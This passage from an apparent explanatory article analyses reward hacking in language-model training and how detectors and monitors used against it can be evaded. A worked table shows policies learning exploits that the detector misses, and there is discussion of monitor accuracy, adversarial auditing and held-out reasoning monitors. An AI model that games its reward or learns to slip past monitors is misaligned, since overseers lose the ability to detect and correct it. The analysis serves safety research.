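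An auditor trained on one kind of exploit transferred only to similar kinds. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77 for transfer between agreement with the user and padding, but 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance, for transfer between either of these and programming exploits. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method also inherits flaws in the preference data. If people prefer padded answers, C is high for padding and the method doesn't treat it as suspicious.

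### A detector in the reward becomes part of the proxy

Once a developer subtracts a penalty for flagged answers, the policy trains on the reward model's score minus the penalty, which is another proxy score. The policy can still earn a higher score through an exploit that the reward model overrates and the detector misses. Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that policies might exploit detectors in this way. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a similar risk when evaluators and policies adapt to each other, because both may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

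A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers contain an exploit worth 1 extra point, the detector catches 95% of these exploits, and each flagged answer loses 3 points. All other answers score the same. Weighting the starting model's probabilities by e^(reward/β), as the ideal policy does, gives:

| KL penalty β | Exploiting answers without the detector | Exploiting answers with it | Exploits that the detector still catches |
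|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 7% | Almost none |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 92% | Almost none |

At β = 0.5, the detector prevents most of the exploitation, although its recall falls from 95% to 4.5%. At β = 0.1, the few exploits it originally missed now dominate, and a chart of flagged answers shows almost nothing wrong. The detector is the same in both cases, but training has removed the exploits it could detect.

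The experiments fit the favourable part of this table better than the unfavourable part. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties based on the probe kept exploitation at 0% in all three runs, so the predicted failure did not appear within 200 steps. The monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the runs that ended in exploitation, and changed little or rose in the others. *Steering RL Training* reports signs that some policies had learned answers their monitor was more likely to misjudge, but there were too few runs to be sure.

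A fall in accuracy is not good evidence by itself, because accuracy depends on how common exploits are. Suppose a monitor is right about 95% of honest answers and 75% of exploits throughout the run. If exploits rise from almost none to 80% of answers, its accuracy falls from 95% to 79%, also a drop of 16 points, even though it recognises both kinds as well as before. Measuring recall at each checkpoint would show whether the monitor was getting worse at finding exploits.

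The monitors with randomly reversed verdicts can't fully test the argument. Their mistakes follow no pattern, so a policy can't learn which exploits will escape detection. It can only benefit from the average share that escapes, as in the run where the penalty was too small. A real detector's mistakes follow patterns, so it may be easier to exploit than a monitor with the same accuracy that errs at random.

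Adversarial auditing addresses the problem directly, because the searching policy looks for the auditor's mistakes before the real training begins. Beigi and colleagues argue that ordinary training then puts less pressure on the auditor than the search did. This depends on how thorough the search was, and a longer training run or a more capable policy could put more pressure on the auditor. Their final policy for Llama-3.1-8B still exploited the programming tests in 18.4% of cases, nearly five times as often as the starting model. The share of those exploits that the auditor flags would show how much of its original accuracy it has kept.

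A developer can keep one detector out of the reward and use it only for measurement. OpenAI's September guidelines take this approach with a model's written reasoning. The Indian Express reports that they recommend using the graders that set the reward to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, but not showing the reasoning to automated graders, so that it stays useful for monitoring. The separation is only partial if the developer keeps changing the reward until the held-out detector stops raising alarms, because choosing between runs this way favours policies whose exploits the detector misses.
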